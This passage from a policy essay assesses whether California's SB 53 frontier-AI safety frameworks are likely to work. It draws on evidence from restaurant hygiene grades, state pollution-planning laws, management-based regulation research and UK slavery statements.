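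| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

The estimated effect is roughly zero. The original model produced a different estimate from the same data because it used a single trend for foodborne and other illnesses in the comparison area. Foodborne admissions fell there while the others rose, but the model applied an average change of −0.05 to both. This made Los Angeles look unusually good on foodborne illness and unusually bad on other illnesses, so the model's estimate of the grades' effect was a 24% reduction.

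The flaw mattered less when the comparison area was all of California, as in the original study. Correcting it there reduced the estimated effect of compulsory cards from 27% to 18%. Ho and colleagues then added campylobacter, a very common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out, and the estimate fell to about 10%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a published reply. They confirmed that admissions fell clearly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, for example if a restaurant chain raised its standards in Orange County as well. But Ho and colleagues tested for such effects and found none, and salmonella had started to decline well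 before 1998. The egg industry's new safety measures, such as testing and vaccinating hens, are a more likely cause of much of the decline.

The new analysis doesn't prove that the grades had no effect on illness. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the corrected designs could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions.

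They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. But Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital data to rule out lenient inspectors as the reason scores rose. Without that evidence, we know that restaurants got better grades and that customers rewarded better grades, but not how much cleaner the kitchens became.

### Why a grade differs from a framework

Customers outside Los Angeles also responded to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with San Francisco and the review website Yelp. When Yelp posted the city's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. Yelp then added an alert only to the pages of restaurants with poor scores, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive another. The alert added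 little information to the score, so the format made a difference.

A safety framework lacks most of what makes a hygiene grade useful. An independent inspector grades every restaurant in the county on the same scale. Customers see the grade at the door before they choose where to eat, and a bad choice may make them ill. Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework, describing in its own terms how it "approaches" safety, and the people who would die in a catastrophe may never have used its product.

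Ho found in 2012 that New York's restaurant inspectors, despite using a common checklist, graded so inconsistently that customers could learn little from the grades, and that the grading system had distorted how the city used its inspectors. Grades for AI developers would be at least as contentious, because the science of testing models is much less mature than food hygiene.

### Pollution plans

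From the late 1980s, several American states tried to reduce toxic pollution by making factories write plans. Under this form of management-based regulation, each plant must review how it works and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk, as Bennear (2007) explains in *Are management-based regulations effective?*

Massachusetts passed one of the best-known of these laws in 1989. A plant that uses large amounts of a listed chemical must work out where and why it uses the chemical, and look for ways to use less. A state-certified planner must approve the plan, and the plant must update it every two years. The plant does not have to carry out the plan, so in this respect the law demands less than SB 53.

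Bennear studied about 31,000 manufacturing plants, using the figures they must report each year to a federal register of toxic releases. She compared plants in 14 states with planning laws to plants elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Plants that had to plan reduced their releases by about 30% more than the others, and the difference lasted about six years.

This is the best evidence in favour of laws that let companies choose their own measures. It is also surprising, since a plant could have written a plan and ignored it. Planning probably worked because it revealed changes that saved money. A manager who had never added up the cost of wasted solvent might learn that a $20,000 filter would save $30,000 a year. Once the plant had made the cheap improvements, further planning achieved little, which would explain why the effect faded.

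States that passed planning laws may have differed from other states in ways that also reduced pollution, though comparing each plant with its own past accounts for any differences that stayed constant. The data are also limited because plants reported their own releases, and totals in pounds don't reflect how toxic the chemicals were.

A frontier developer that writes a framework may also find easy improvements, such as making someone responsible for revoking former employees' access to model weights. But the pollution study gives no reason to expect that planning alone will produce expensive precautions, such as longer tests, stronger security or a delayed release. Researchers also have no annual register of catastrophic risk that they could use to check whether the frameworks are working.

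### When planning rules suit a risk

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) examined when a government should require plans instead of prescribing technologies or setting limits on harm. They looked at food safety, chemical accidents and pollution prevention. They argue that a technology rule works best when firms are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, and a limit on harm works best when officials can measure the harm. Planning rules suit cases in which firms differ and officials cannot easily measure the harm.

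Catastrophic risk from AI fits the condition about measurement very well. A state can't wait to count disasters, and it can't infer much from a year without one about how close a company came to causing one. It is less clear whether AI fits the condition about differences between firms. Frontier developers are few and train their models in broadly similar ways, so a single rule, such as one on protecting model weights, might suit them all, at least until their methods change.

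Coglianese and Lazer argue that the further a firm's interests diverge from the public's, the more closely officials need to check both its plan and how it carries the plan out. In American meat plants, for instance, companies write their own plans for controlling hazards, but government inspectors check the plans and records and can stop a plant from selling its products. The EU's AI Office has a similar role, while California requires plans but has no equivalent inspector.

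The chemical industry also has a voluntary version, called Responsible Care. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes it as a trade association programme under which managers assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train staff and inform the surrounding community. It does not require any particular technology or level of performance. The Seoul commitments resemble it, but chemical companies that join Responsible Care must still follow federal rules on accident prevention.

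### Comparable information

People responded most strongly to disclosures they could compare at a glance. Diners in Los Angeles only had to compare restaurants' letter grades for hygiene. Readers of privacy policies had to compare thousands of words that each company organized differently, and slavery statements often had no topics in common.

An AI law could require every developer to report the results of the same few tests in the same form. This would help, but companies can change their behaviour to suit a score. Ho and colleagues cite a study which concluded that report cards for heart surgery had made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A developer could similarly train a model to do well on the published tests and neglect dangers the tests do not cover. Free-form frameworks are harder to game this way, though mainly because they offer no score to improve.

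Specialists can make raw information more useful. Ho, in *Fudging the nudge* (2012), argues that cities should publish detailed inspection data so that outsiders can test how well the system works and explain the results to consumers. The Future of Life Institute's panel already tries to do this for AI. It could do much more if developers had to publish their test results in full, or if California released the incident reports and internal risk summaries that it keeps confidential. The state would first have to remove any material that would help attackers.

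### An audience that can act

Restaurant customers can take their business away from a dirty kitchen, and they do so to protect themselves. Website visitors couldn't avoid tracking by switching sites if every competing site tracked them too. Customers of a company that tolerates forced labour can shop elsewhere, but doing so benefits workers they will never meet, and many customers will choose the cheaper product.

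Frontier AI is closest to the last case, so ordinary customers are unlikely to be the readers of a framework who influence what the developer does. A government can put pressure on developers as a customer, for example by buying only from those that meet a minimum standard, but this has no effect on a developer that doesn't want its business.

In the pollution cases, the most important reader of the plan was probably the plant's own manager. Planning changed conduct without outside pressure because the person who learned about the waste could stop it and keep the savings. This is a modest argument for requiring frameworks even from a developer that doesn't care about safety and whose customers don't either, since it would still have reason to adopt precautions that pay for themselves once it noticed them.

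### An enforceable baseline

The precedents with the best results combined disclosure with rules on conduct. Los Angeles restaurants had to meet the health department's minimum standard whether or not they displayed a grade, so the grade cards rewarded them for doing better than the law required. Factories that wrote pollution plans still had to obey federal and state limits on what they released. When the FTC went beyond cases about broken privacy promises, it used its power to stop unfair practices, which Congress had given it decades before the web existed.

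Section 54 has no such baseline for supply chains. Holding someone in slavery is a crime in the UK, but companies have no general duty to check whether their foreign suppliers do so. Of the four laws, this one most resembles SB 53's approach to the content of a framework, and it has the fewest demonstrated results. The comparison is imperfect because the British government also failed to enforce the duty to publish. With better enforcement, more companies would have published statements, and some would have admitted that they had done nothing.

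California's general law already provides a baseline, as a defender of SB 53 could point out, but frontier developers there have no equivalent of the health code, in which a restaurant owner can look up the required refrigerator temperature before opening.
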